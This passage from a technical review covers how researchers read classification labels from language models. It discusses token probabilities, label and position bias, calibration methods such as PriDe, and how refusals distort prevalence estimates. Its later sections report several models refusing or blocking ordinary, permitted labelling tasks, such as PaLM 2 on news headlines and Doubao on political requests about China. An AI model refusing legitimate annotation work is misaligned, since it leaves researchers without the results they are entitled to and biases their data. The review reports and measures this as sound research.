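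The baseline was first-token scoring. Making the model write its choice in a JSON field that allowed only valid options raised the score by 0.148 for the US vote in 2016, and by 0.242 and 0.218 for the German votes in 2017 and 2025. Letting the model answer freely and then classify its own reply helped nearly as much (0.127, 0.215 and 0.184). Prefilling "My answer is" before the token that the software reads helped much less (0.013, 0.069 and 0.059), and only the gain for the 2017 German vote was statistically significant. On a survey of US social attitudes, prefilling lowered the score by 0.021.

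Part of the gap comes from invalid responses, which Ahnert and colleagues counted as wrong. The methods based on token probabilities produced more of them, especially with reasoning models. These methods were also less consistent. The researchers presented the options as full text or as letters, in normal or reversed order, and measured agreement across these versions with Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For models of 32B to 70B, kappa was 0.27 with first-token scoring, 0.32 with the added opening, 0.74 with the JSON field and 0.76 with free text. Among the smallest models (1B to 3B), first-token scoring was more consistent than free text, with a kappa of 0.34 compared with 0.20.

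The probabilities themselves could be useful for surveys that need the share of people who would choose each option. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found that tuned models put most of their probability on one option. On more than half of the items, a simulated person gave the same answer every time. Asking the model in a single call to describe how answers would be distributed produced less than half the error of adding up the answers of many simulated people.

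*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) found much smaller differences with Qwen3.5-9B. It measures a simulation's value in real respondents. Percentages stated by the model were worth 5.7 respondents, or 6.5 after rescaling, compared with 7.0 for next-token probabilities and 7.5 for a panel of sixteen simulated people. The errors of the stated percentages and the token probabilities correlated at 0.84, so the two methods mostly went wrong on the same questions.

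These studies compare different things, so they contradict each other less than it may seem. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026), a review of the field, makes this point about earlier comparisons, noting that a method can predict the overall distribution of answers to one question well without reproducing how one person's answers relate to each other. Survey research also differs from text classification in that it aims to match human respondents, so a way of reading the model's answer that does better in survey tests is not necessarily closer to what the model would have written.

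### Where to read the label when the model reasons first

A reasoning model writes its reasoning before its answer, so the software has to read the label from the answer. Token probabilities also differ between the two parts. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports that a confidence measure based on these probabilities was 3% to 20% higher in the answer than in the reasoning.

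Researchers locate the label in different ways. Ahnert and colleagues took the first token after the reasoning. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) had ordinary models generate a single token and compared the option letters there. It let reasoning models write up to 512 tokens, required them to finish with "Answer:" and a letter, and compared the option letters directly after the colon. A fixed phrase lets the software find the right position even if the model adds a sentence before its answer.

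Either approach fails if the model reaches its token limit before answering. When Verma ran Qwen3-8B on GSM8K with reasoning switched on and a limit of 256 tokens, the reasoning used all 256 tokens in every reply, and measured accuracy was 8.4%. *SLMJury* (2026), which tests small models as judges of other models' work, describes the same problem with a limit of 10 tokens, which is enough for a one-word verdict but not for models that always reason first. The researchers gave those models 8,192 tokens. If many labels from a reasoning model are missing, the replies may have been truncated, so it helps to check for this before counting them as refusals.

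Even at the right position, the probability means something different. Let x be the prompt and r one particular piece of reasoning. The software reads p(y | x, r), the probability of label y given that reasoning. The model's overall probability for the label averages over all the reasoning it might have written:

p(y | x) = Σ p(r | x) p(y | x, r).

By the end of its reasoning, a model has usually stated its decision, so p(y | x, r) is close to 0 or 1. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examines why models acting as judges rarely use the permitted verdict CONFLICTING, and it used token probabilities to check whether that verdict had been a close second. In 279 replies with written reasoning, the chosen verdict had a median probability of 1.000 and a minimum of 0.99998. In the 57 cases where the judge had wrongly passed over CONFLICTING, that verdict was not among the 20 most likely tokens. The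 paper points out that the judge may still have considered CONFLICTING, because it had already made its decision in the reasoning.

A probability of 1.000 after reasoning should therefore not count as certainty about the label. To estimate the uncertainty, a user can have the model reason several times and count the answers. If seven of ten runs end in "benign" and three in "hateful", the estimate for benign is about 0.7, even though the probability within each run was almost 1. Ten runs give only a rough estimate and cost ten times as much as one.

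Skipping the reasoning takes less compute. *Do Stop Me Now* (2025), which uses first-token probabilities to recognise boilerplate replies early, inserted an empty reasoning block into the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 8B and Phi-4 Reasoning Plus and read the token that followed. This restores a graded score from a single pass. But the model produces that score without reasoning, so its label may differ from the one it would give in normal use.

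## Why do models favour one label whatever the text says?

Even when the label is read from the right position, the model may favour one label whatever the text says. This bias, called the label prior, rarely matters when a text clearly belongs to one class, but it can decide close cases. Because it pushes them all towards the same label, it can distort corpus totals as well as individual labels.

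A model can favour a label because the label's word is more common in the text the model learned from, or because the examples in the prompt favour it. The result can also depend on the label's letter, its place in the list, how many other ways there are to express the same answer, and whether there is a space before the label.

### Common words and recent examples

The best-known early evidence comes from GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave the model a few labelled texts followed by one to classify. With four film reviews as examples, changing only their order could raise the accuracy of the 2.7-billion-parameter version from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%.

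GPT-3 favoured one label partly because it tended to repeat labels from the examples in its prompt, especially those near the end. In one case, three of the four examples were positive and the last was negative, and the model labelled nearly 90% of a balanced test set negative. On DBPedia, where the task is to sort encyclopaedia entries into 14 topics, adding a single example lowered the smaller model's average accuracy from 36.0% to 25.9%, because the model often repeated that example's topic. The "Answer: C" template that shifted Llama 2's answers probably worked in a similar way.

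GPT-3 still favoured some labels when the prompt contained no examples. It chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist" on DBPedia, which has equal numbers of entries for each topic. Zhao and colleagues found a correlation of 0.67 between how often a topic's name appears on the web and how often the model predicted it. This correlation is moderate and based on only 14 labels, so word frequency is probably one of several causes.

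### Letters and positions

Replacing label words with letters avoids the difference between "book" and "artist", but models also favour some letters over others. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested 20 models on three multiple-choice benchmarks. In one test, they moved every correct answer to the same letter. Llama-30B scored 53.1% on MMLU with the original order, 68.2% when the right answer was always A and 41.2% when it was always D. GPT-3.5-turbo did best with C (74.2%) and worst with D (60.9%).

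In an ordinary list, A always labels the first option, so this test can't show whether the model favours the token A or the first position. The researchers separated the two effects with two further experiments. To measure the imbalance, they grouped the questions by correct letter, calculated the model's accuracy on each group, and took the standard deviation of those accuracies. A value of 0 means the model is equally accurate whichever letter is correct.

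For GPT-3.5-turbo on MMLU, the standard deviation was 5.5 points. It was still 5.1 when the researchers shuffled the letters, so that B could label the first option or the last. It fell to 1.0 when they removed the letters and had the model write out its chosen option. Most of this model's preference was therefore for the letters rather than the positions. Position mattered more in some other models. Removing the letters lowered the standard deviation for Llama-30B only from 8.5 to 7.0, and raised it for Llama-2-13B from 7.5 to 9.6, perhaps because that model's preferences for letters and for positions had partly cancelled out.

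Frequency in the training text does not fully explain the letter preference either, because models of different sizes from the same Llama family, trained on the same data, favoured different letters. Simple prompting did not remove the preference. Telling GPT-3.5-turbo that the options were in random order left the standard deviation at 6.1, and asking it to reason step by step lowered it only to 4.5.

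### Several ways to say the same thing

A label word also competes with its synonyms for probability. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a quiz question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. Only "whirlpool bath" makes sense among the listed options, but a language model gives much of its probability to "bathtub", which is not on the list. A wrong option can then score higher than the right one because it is a more common phrase. In another example, GPT-3 picks "USA" over "Canada" as the most populous country in North America, but picks "Canada" if the other option reads "U.S. of A."

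The same can happen with classification labels. A model that considers a post hateful might begin its answer with "offensive", "toxic" or "abusive". The number of likely alternatives to "benign" could be smaller or larger, depending on the prompt. This competition also lowers the answer mass. Using letters as labels largely avoids the problem but introduces the letter preferences described above. Letters may be a worse choice for recent models, since Cook and Song found that single-token identifiers lowered accuracy compared with full labels.

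### The space before the letter

In many models' vocabularies, "A" and "A" with a space in front are different tokens, each with its own probability. Suppose a prompt ends in "Answer:", where a space would normally come before the letter. The model might give probabilities of 0.55 to A and 0.40 to B with a space, but only 0.01 and 0.03 to the same letters without one. Software that looks up only the letters without a space would choose B, with a rescaled score of 0.75, although A is the more likely answer.

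Adding up the probabilities of each letter's versions fixes this, giving A 0.56 and B 0.43. If the software reads generated text, it can strip the spaces instead, as Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues (2025) do in *MORABLES*, a benchmark that asks models to pick the moral of a fable. Full words need an extra check, because a label can be one token with a space in front and several without.

### What later models do

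Marcuzzo and colleagues also counted how often four more recent models chose each of the five options. The correct answers were spread almost evenly, with 19% to 21% at each position. GPT-4o's choices stayed within 2 percentage points of the true share at every position. Llama 3.3 70B chose the second option 25.5% of the time, although it was correct for 21.2% of the fables. DeepSeek V3 chose the last option 14.3% of the time, although it was correct for 20.2%.

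With a few hundred fables, even a model without a preference would miss the true shares by a point or two, so the evidence is stronger for DeepSeek than for Llama. Both patterns also appeared when the options were numbered instead of lettered, which suggests a preference for certain positions. For most of the 2023 models, the letters had mattered more than the positions.

Other tests found larger effects. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (Lelièvre, Waldock and colleagues, 2025) moved the correct answers to teacher-exam questions to each letter in turn, and some models did worse when the answer was D. D was always the last option, so the cause could be either the letter or the position. *SCOPE* (Jeong, Kim and Whangbo, 2025) placed the correct MMLU answers only in positions that Claude 3 Haiku tended not to choose, and the model's accuracy fell from 67.0% to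 53.3%.

The preference can be extreme when a model compares two texts. In *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had models judge which of two chatbot replies was better, then swapped the replies and asked again. On the benchmark MT-Bench, Llama-3.1-8B chose the same reply both times in only 25.2% of pairs. Random choice would give 50%, so in most pairs the model was following the label or the position. Qwen3-32B chose the same reply in 83.4% of pairs.

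The size of the label prior therefore varies a lot between models, and a preference measured in one is a poor guide to another. The newest models in these tests date from 2025, so a user of a late-2026 model can't assume that the problem has gone. They can easily check by swapping the label order on a few hundred texts.

### Dividing out the prior

The simplest correction estimates the lean from an input that contains no information and then removes it. Zhao and colleagues call this contextual calibration. The user keeps the whole prompt, including any examples, but replaces the text with something empty of content, such as "N/A". An unbiased model should then find all labels equally likely. Whatever it gives instead is the estimated prior, and the user divides each label's score by it:

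calibrated score of y = [q(y) / q₀(y)] / Σ [q(l) / q₀(l)],

where q(y) is the rescaled score of label y for the real text, q₀(y) is its rescaled score for the content-free input, and the sum runs over all permitted labels.

Suppose the content-free input gives positive 0.7 and negative 0.3, and a film review gives positive 0.6 and negative 0.4. Without calibration, the review counts as positive. The calculation then goes as follows:

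| Step | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the content-free input | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Score for the review | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Second row divided by first | 0.86 | 1.33 |
| Rescaled to add up to 1 | 0.39 | 0.61 |

The correction changes the label to negative. The model scored the review as more positive than negative, but gave it a lower positive score than it gives when there is no review. With two labels, the correction is the same as raising the threshold for a positive label from 0.5 to 0.7.

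When the prompt contained no examples, calibration raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model from 43.9% to 73.9% on news topics and from 22.0% to 59.7% on DBPedia. Accuracy on RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, stayed at 57.8%. With eight examples in the prompt, accuracy on RTE fell slightly, from 66.2% to 65.5%. The method needs only a few extra calls for each prompt, however large the corpus, but the user has to repeat them after any change to the instructions or examples.

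To counter competition between wordings, Holtzman and colleagues similarly divide the probability of each answer after the full question by its probability after a short neutral string, such as "? the answer is:". A rare phrase like "whirlpool bath" has a low probability after both, so the division makes up for its rarity. The logarithm of this ratio is the domain-conditional pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more likely the question makes the answer than the neutral string does.

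For the largest GPT-3, this division raised accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on the science benchmark OpenBookQA. But on the easier part of ARC, another set of science questions, accuracy fell from 73.5% to 63.3%. Some answers are unlikely because they are wrong, and the division can raise their scores too much.

Both methods depend on a stand-in for "no text". *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023), a survey, describes a variant that replaces "N/A" with random words from the corpus, so that the input looks more like the real texts. *Batch Calibration* (2023) estimates the bias from the texts themselves. The user runs the model on a batch, averages each label's score over it, and divides each text's scores by those averages. If positive averages 0.7 and negative 0.3 over the batch, the review above flips to negative, as before. This method needs no extra model calls, but it treats the whole difference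 between the averages as bias.

### Rotating the options

Another approach changes the order of the options and combines the results. With four options, the software runs each question four times, moving every option one letter along each time, and averages each option's probability across the runs. Each option appears beside each letter once, so no option gains from a favoured letter. Trying all orders would be more thorough, but it would take 24 runs per question for four options and 40,320 for eight.

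Zheng and colleagues reduce the cost with a method called PriDe. It assumes that the probability of a letter is the product of a preference for the letter and a belief about the option beside it:

P(letter i) ∝ prior(letter i) × content(option beside letter i).

The method also assumes that reordering the options changes neither term. Over a full set of rotations, each letter is paired with each option once, so the content terms add the same amount to every letter's average log P. Any remaining difference between the averages comes from the prior, which the software can therefore estimate without knowing the correct answers.

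Suppose a model must classify a post as "hateful" or "benign". When A means "hateful" and B means "benign", it gives A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.4. With the meanings swapped, it gives A 0.9 and B 0.1. The model chose A both times, so it classified the same post as hateful and then as benign.

1. Averaging the logarithms is the same as taking the geometric mean. For A this is √(0.6 × 0.9) = 0.73, and for B it is √(0.4 × 0.1) = 0.20.
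2. Rescaled to add up to 1, the prior is 0.79 for A and 0.21 for B.
3. In the first order, dividing by the prior and rescaling gives hateful 0.29 and benign 0.71.
4. In the second order, the same steps also give hateful 0.29 and benign 0.71.

PriDe reduces computation by estimating the prior from a small share of the questions and applying the average to the rest. Running 5% of four-option questions in all four rotations and the rest once takes an average of 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.15 runs per question. The table shows average changes for the 20 models on the harder part of ARC, with no examples in the prompt. "Imbalance" is the standard deviation across letters described earlier.

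| Method | Runs per question | Change in imbalance, in points | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the letters | 1 | −5.1 | −2.9 |
| PriDe, prior from 5% of questions | 1.15 | −5.6 | +1.3 |
| PriDe, prior from 40% of questions | 2.2 | −7.3 | +2.9 |
| Rotating every question | 4 | −8.6 | +5.7 |

PriDe achieves about two thirds of full rotation's reduction in imbalance with a small part of the extra computation. It mostly changes answers in which the model had low confidence. Full rotation also changes confident answers, and some of its gain in accuracy may come from averaging several attempts. PriDe can do harm when a model has little bias, as with Llama-2-70B, whose imbalance on this benchmark rose from 2.3 to 5.2 points.

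A prior estimated on one subject worked reasonably well on others, but accuracy could drop slightly when the subjects were very different, and the researchers recommend estimating it again when the material changes. PriDe also needs probabilities, which GPT-3.5-turbo did not supply, so the researchers generated 100 answers per prompt instead. This would be expensive for a large corpus.

A model can choose each letter equally often overall and still change its answer to a question when the options are reordered. *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs* (Guda, Francis and colleagues, 2025) measured how much each option's probability varied across different orders of the list. Across three small models and four benchmarks, PriDe raised accuracy by an average of 42% relative to the starting level, but this variation nearly tripled. PriDe can even out the letters overall without removing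 the dependence on order, because it applies the same correction to every question.

Averaging over all the orders necessarily removes that dependence. It usually raised accuracy too, though Phi-2's accuracy on ARC fell from 55.2% to 45.5%. To reduce the computation, Guda and colleagues processed the question once and reused the result for every order, which saved up to 54.4% of the tokens. Classification could benefit more, because the text is often much longer than the list of labels. With 300 tokens of text and instructions, 20 tokens of labels and four orders, the software would process 380 tokens instead of 1,280. This only works if the labels come after the text.

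Rotating the answer options removes preferences for a letter or a position, but not for the label itself, which matters more in classification than in exams. If a model prefers the word "benign", that preference is present in every rotation, and PriDe counts it as part of the content. Contextual and batch calibration can correct it, at least if it is the same for all texts. A preference that depends on the topic, such as a drift towards neutral labels on sensitive subjects, would need a separate estimate for each topic.

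### Training the preference away

Researchers have recently tried changing the model instead of its output. Guda and colleagues trained a small add-on to the model's weights, penalizing any variation in an option's probability when the options were reordered. This training requires no correct answers. A model that always gave every option the same probability would avoid the penalty but be useless, so the researchers also penalized indecision. On average, the variation fell by 58% and the spread of accuracy across orders fell by 27%. After training, the model needs only one run per text.

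Zheng, Yuan and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. Their method shows the model each four-option question in five orders and rewards it for being right and for giving the same answer as in the other orders. They then tested all 24 orders and measured the share that agreed with the model's most common answer. These are the results on a small subset of MMLU:

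| Model | No correction | PriDe | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With reward for consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.9% | 69.5% | 77.9% | 81.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.6% | 79.9% | 83.7% | 88.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 86.0% | 84.1% | 91.4% | 91.8% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same kind of task alone produced much of the gain, and nearly all of it for the largest model. PriDe did little for consistency, which agrees with the results of Guda and colleagues. Training on all 24 orders instead of five took nearly five times as much computation and, for Llama, raised the share of questions with a correct majority answer from 75% to 77%.

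Some preference remained after training. On JudgeBench, another test in which models compare two replies, the trained Llama model made the same choice in 79.0% of cases when only the labels changed, but in 45.5% when only the order changed. Training also requires access to the model's weights and enough computing power, so most users of commercial models will have to rely on rotation or calibration instead.

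### When calibration makes the labels worse

Calibration assumes that the content-free input has no right answer. That is plausible for film reviews, since "N/A" is neither positive nor negative, but in hate-speech detection an empty post is benign. If a model reasonably scores the empty post 0.95 benign and 0.05 hateful, contextual calibration treats this as bias. An ordinary post that scores 0.90 benign then falls to 0.32 after calibration and is classified as hateful.

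Even without such an obvious mistake, the choice of input affects accuracy. On a news-topic task, Zhao and colleagues found that calibrating with "N/A" raised accuracy from 48.5% to 64.5%, while "abc" raised it only to 57.3%. On film reviews, "the" gave 69.1% and "the man." gave 79.4%. All four inputs beat no calibration, and averaging "N/A", an empty string and a mask symbol did well on both tasks. *Calibration in Deep Learning* notes that a poor estimate of the bias is a particular problem when the input has several sentences, as in tasks that compare two statements. Chat models may also respond to an empty input by asking for the missing text, so the label probabilities come from a situation unlike ordinary classification.

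Batch calibration can introduce errors when one class really is more common than another. Suppose 90% of the posts in a corpus are benign and an unbiased model gives benign an average score of 0.90. Batch calibration divides each post's benign score by 0.90 and its hateful score by 0.10. A post with a benign score of 0.80 then has a score of 0.31 after normalization, so it is labelled hateful. This inflates the estimated prevalence of hateful posts, which the method was supposed to correct. Using human labels to choose a batch with equal numbers of each class avoids this.

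Holtzman and colleagues' results on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, suggest that other kinds of division carry a similar risk. Scores that ignored the passage were right 62.2% of the time with some versions of GPT-3 and 37.8% with others. These figures add up to 100%, as they would if some versions always answered yes and the others always answered no, so one answer must be correct much more often than the other. Dividing out the prior lowered the smallest version's accuracy from 58.5% to 53.5% but raised the largest version's from 62.5% to 64.0%.

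An even spread of labels is a poor goal in itself. In one experiment with Claude 3 Haiku, Jeong and colleagues removed the option letters and shuffled the options. The model's choices became almost perfectly even, but its accuracy fell to 23.8%, about the same as guessing among four options. Accuracy on a sample with human labels is a better guide to whether a correction has helped.

No method in this family can repair a small answer mass. Each of them multiplies the label probabilities by some weights w and rescales:

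new score of y = w(y) p(y) / Σ w(l) p(l).

As with the plain rescaled score, the size of the answer mass cancels out.

In the earlier example of a probable refusal, "I" had a probability of 0.70, "benign" 0.12 and "hateful" 0.05. Suppose a content-free input gives benign 0.8 and hateful 0.2. Dividing each label's original probability by its content-free probability gives 0.15 for benign and 0.25 for hateful, or 0.375 and 0.625 after rescaling. Calibration changes the label from benign to hateful, but the model's most likely reply is still a refusal. The answer mass has to be calculated from the original probabilities, before any rescaling, and a user who stores only calibrated scores can't recover it.

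## When do models refuse to label, and what does that do to the totals?

Calibration can't recover a label that the model refused to give. Models and filters tend to reject the most offensive texts, so a user who drops the unlabeled rows may undercount hate speech. A few missing labels would do little harm if they were spread evenly across the corpus.

### Refused, blocked or unusable

In a written refusal, the model replies in words but declines the task. *Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways* (Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Google's PaLM 2, which answered a request to label a news headline with "I'm not able to help with that, as I'm only a language model". A blocked response comes from the provider's filter instead of the model. An unusable reply contains text but no valid label, perhaps because the model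 invented a category, broke the format or ran out of tokens. Falcon-7b, a small open model in the same study, answered one question about toxicity with only a list of words such as "trump2024".

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A user can often fix an unusable reply by changing the format or the token limit, and a blocked request sometimes goes through when sent again. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026), which was not a labelling study, OpenAI rejected four requests to its gpt-6-luna as possible policy violations, and all four went through on a second try. Retrying helped much less in *Code as a Weapon* (2026), where several models classified prompts that ask for malicious code. Of 131 errors from gpt-oss-120b, 8 cleared on a second pass. The researchers attribute the remaining 123 to a filter at the company that hosted the model, so the same open model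 might have labelled those prompts on another host.

A filter may also apply to the whole prompt at once. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) gave models up to 1,024 encyclopaedia summaries in one request. GLM-5.3's filter rejected every prompt of the largest size, and the error message did not identify which summary was responsible. Kimi K3's filter blocked ten identical requests in a row, although the same prompt had passed twice before. Labelling several posts per request to save money carries the same risk. If 1% of posts would trigger the filter, a batch of ten has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6% chance of containing at least one. When it does, the harmless posts in the batch lose their labels too.

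Sorting the failures automatically can introduce new errors. In *RefusalBench* (2026), a test on biology research prompts, most refusals by Anthropic's models in one round came back as filtered responses. Software that searches replies for phrases such as "I can't" would have missed them. Palmyra X5, one of the models that sorted the replies, made the opposite error. It marked 58.1% of them as non-responsive, but when the researchers checked, they found long technical answers.

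### Why a labelling request can look like a harmful one

A labelling prompt combines a harmless instruction with a text that may be harmful. A filter that scans the prompt for prohibited content can react to the text regardless of the instruction. The model can make a similar mistake because safety training teaches it to decline requests for hateful or violent material, and those requests often contain the same words as the posts a researcher wants to classify.

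The clearest evidence comes from a related task. Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, asked nine models to remove the toxicity from hateful posts while keeping the meaning. The instruction was always the same and was meant to reduce harm, yet refusal rates ranged from about 3% to 32%, depending on the model and dataset. These rates include replies that rewrote the post but added moral advice, so outright refusals were rarer. For almost every model, the refused posts had a higher average toxicity score than the dataset as a whole.

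Translating English posts into Chinese before rewriting them, and back into English afterwards, cut the refusal rate from 11.78% to 1.09%. The purpose of the request stayed the same, so the language of the posts must have contributed to the refusals. Translation might also reduce refusals in labelling, but it can soften a slur or lose a dialect, so a user would need to check the labels for translated posts against human ones.

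Explaining the purpose of the task does not always prevent missing labels. The prompt in *CRADLE Bench* (2025), a benchmark on mental-health crises, made clear that the task was annotation, but Gemini 2.5 Pro returned no valid output for 14 of 600 texts because Google's filter classed them as prohibited content.

### PaLM 2 and the news headlines

The largest documented loss of labels comes from an older model. Atreja and colleagues collected 362,928 annotations from PaLM 2, Falcon-7b and the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT. The models labelled the toxicity of comments, the sentiment of film reviews, the stance of tweets towards rumours and the framing of news headlines. For most tasks the researchers tried 16 prompts, which differed in length and in whether they defined the labels, asked for an explanation or asked for numerical scores. They called a reply compliant if their software could extract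 a valid answer from it.

On the news framing task, where the nine labels included gun rights and public opinion, PaLM 2 complied with 40.43% of the prompts that did not define the labels and 0.73% of those that did. The researchers attribute its low compliance on this task to frequent refusals, although replies that were invalid in other ways also counted as non-compliant. Adding definitions raised ChatGPT's compliance from 89.78% to 98.53%.

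The researchers suggest that prompts with several definitions are harder to follow. That fits Falcon-7b, which often failed to follow its instructions, but it explains PaLM 2's refusals less well. A safety filter triggered by words in the definitions would also produce this pattern, though the experiment can't show whether that happened.

PaLM 2 complied with more than 99% of the prompts about toxic comments but refused some about headlines. A user who had tested it only on toxic comments, because they looked like the most dangerous material, would not have expected those refusals.

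The refusals also inflated PaLM 2's accuracy, because Atreja and colleagues scored only compliant replies. On news framing, PaLM 2 scored 62% and ChatGPT 61%, but PaLM 2 gave valid answers to only about 21% of the prompts, compared with 94% for ChatGPT. If those accuracy figures pool all compliant replies, counting the rest as errors would lower accuracy to about 13% for PaLM 2 and 57% for ChatGPT.

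### Models of 2025 and 2026

In the most extreme recent case, Gemini 2.5 Flash blocked every attempt to use it as a judge of chatbot replies, citing safety reasons. *Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) compared how strongly ChatGPT and Gemini moderate their replies in the web app and through the API. The study sent both systems 100 sensitive questions and statements, and planned to have language models judge which of two replies was more heavily moderated. After Gemini blocked the task, GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the replies instead. Gemini had already responded to the same statements through the API, so the statements alone do not explain the block.

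Saffari and Pierri (2026), in *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to classify about 6,000 videos as harmful or not, and the filter blocked only about 1.1% of them. In *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether other models had refused harmful requests in English and Somali or complied with them. For 34 replies, Anthropic's interface returned the stop code "refusal" instead of a label. The table compares these cases with the two studies of crisis texts and malicious prompts described above.

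| Material to label | Model | Labels lost to refusals or blocks |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok videos | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.1% |
| Texts about mental-health crises | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14 of 600 (2.3%) |
| Replies to harmful requests | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34 of 800 (4.3%) |
| Prompts from the most openly harmful source | gpt-oss-120b | 115 of 520 (22.1%) |
| Pairs of replies to sensitive statements | Gemini 2.5 Flash | All |

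The missing items were rarely a random sample. For gpt-oss-120b, 115 of the 123 lasting blocks were on prompts from one source, a collection of explicit requests for harmful behaviour. The filter blocked 4.8% of TikTok videos with nudity and 2.6% of sexually suggestive ones. These two rates are rough because Saffari and Pierri could link only 23 of the 64 blocks to a category. In *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026), where models predicted how people would feel on seeing an image, GPT-4.1's filter blocked explicit sexual images and Gemini 2.5 Flash's also blocked severe gore. Such images presumably provoke some of the strongest reactions, so their absence would narrow the range of emotions in the results.

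Such losses are easy to overlook. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), which describes a small Portuguese-language model, used Claude to grade replies to a set of test questions. Claude refused to grade any reply to two of the six safety questions, so the average for that category rested on four questions. The original report did not disclose this.

On everyday research material, current models seem to return a usable label almost every time. Hilbig (2026), in *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs*, ran nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4, on 34 classification tasks from political science, several of them about incivility, toxicity or political violence. Of 147,825 replies, 95 (0.064%) were unusable. Hilbig does not count refusals separately, but any refusal that came back as plain text would be among those 95. However, the commercial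 models ran under settings that enforce or encourage a valid format, and such settings may produce a label where the model would otherwise have refused.

With ten items per prompt, some models did far worse on certain tasks. Gemma 4 26B gave unusable replies for 72% of items in a task on information requests to the Mexican government, and GPT-5.5 did so for 68% in one on protest events. Hilbig describes these as format or label errors. Counting them as refusals would overstate how cautious the models are.

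Refusal rates on other tasks are a poor substitute for refusal rates on labelling. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) found that, before the Swedish election, six models refused 0.9% of 148,302 requests to write essays, posts and other texts about political issues. On *EnigmaForge* (2026), a set of puzzles hidden in stories, the provider's filter blocked Claude Fable 5.1 on 585 of 600 attempts, while GPT-6 Astra had no blocks. Claude Fable 5.1 scored at least 0.91 on the 14 puzzles that reached it, so ability was not the obstacle. These results show how much providers can differ on identical material, but not how often either model would decline to label a hateful post.

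### A model that would not label political requests

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, gave four Chinese models 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. They asked the models only to classify each request as mobilizing people, for example by organizing a petition, or merely expressing an opinion. Half of the requests were mobilizing. A third of the 216 concerned China, a third a foreign democracy and a third a fictional place. Each model saw every request under two wordings of the task, for 432 calls per model.

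DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6 never refused. Doubao, a model from ByteDance, refused 62 times, with a stock reply that contained no label:

| Requests | Mobilizing | Not mobilizing |
|---|---|---|
| About China | 61 of 72 refused | 1 of 72 refused |
| About a foreign democracy | 0 of 72 | 0 of 72 |
| About a fictional place | 0 of 72 | 0 of 72 |

Doubao labelled all the non-political requests that the researchers included for comparison, even those about organizing an activity, so the combination of China, politics and mobilization seems to have triggered the refusals. The wording of the task made some difference. Of the 36 mobilizing requests about China, Doubao refused 25 under both wordings and 11 under only one, so rewording the task could have recovered a label for almost a third of them. But the researchers made each call only once, and some of that variation may be chance.

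The other three models labelled some requests that they refused to help with. Of the political requests that only expressed criticism or support, they correctly classified 95.2% as non-mobilizing. Yet when asked to fulfil the requests, they refused in 127 of the 618 cases that they had labelled non-mobilizing, or about a fifth. This figure is provisional because it compares labels given in Chinese with refusals of the same requests in English. Still, a high refusal rate on a chatbot benchmark does not mean that a model will refuse to classify similar texts.

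### How refusals change the prevalence

Let π be the true prevalence of a class such as hateful posts. Let r₁ be the share of hateful posts that the model refuses to label, and r₀ the share of benign posts. If every label the model does give is correct, the prevalence among the answered posts is

π(1 − r₁) / [π(1 − r₁) + (1 − π)(1 − r₀)].

The top of the fraction is the share of the corpus that is hateful and has a label. The bottom is the share that has any label. Take a corpus of 1,000 posts, 300 of them hateful, and a model that refuses 40% of the hateful posts and 5% of the benign ones:

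| | Hateful | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts in the corpus | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Refused | 120 | 35 | 155 |
| Answered | 180 | 665 | 845 |

The apparent prevalence is 180 / 845 = 21.3%, but the true figure is 30%. Every label in the table is right, so checking the accuracy of the answered posts would not reveal the problem. Labelling more posts would not help either, because the model would refuse the same share of each class in a corpus of a million.

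Writing the formula in terms of odds makes the cause easier to see. The odds of a class are its share divided by the share of everything else, and refusals change them as follows:

apparent odds = true odds × (1 − r₁) / (1 − r₀).

Refusals change the odds of hate speech only through the ratio of the two answer rates. In the example, the ratio is 0.60 / 0.95 = 0.63, which lowers the odds from 0.43 to 0.27. If the model refused 15.5% of both classes, it would lose the same 155 posts, but the apparent prevalence would be 30%. If it refused benign posts more often, perhaps because it wouldn't label news reports about violence, hate speech would look more common than it is.

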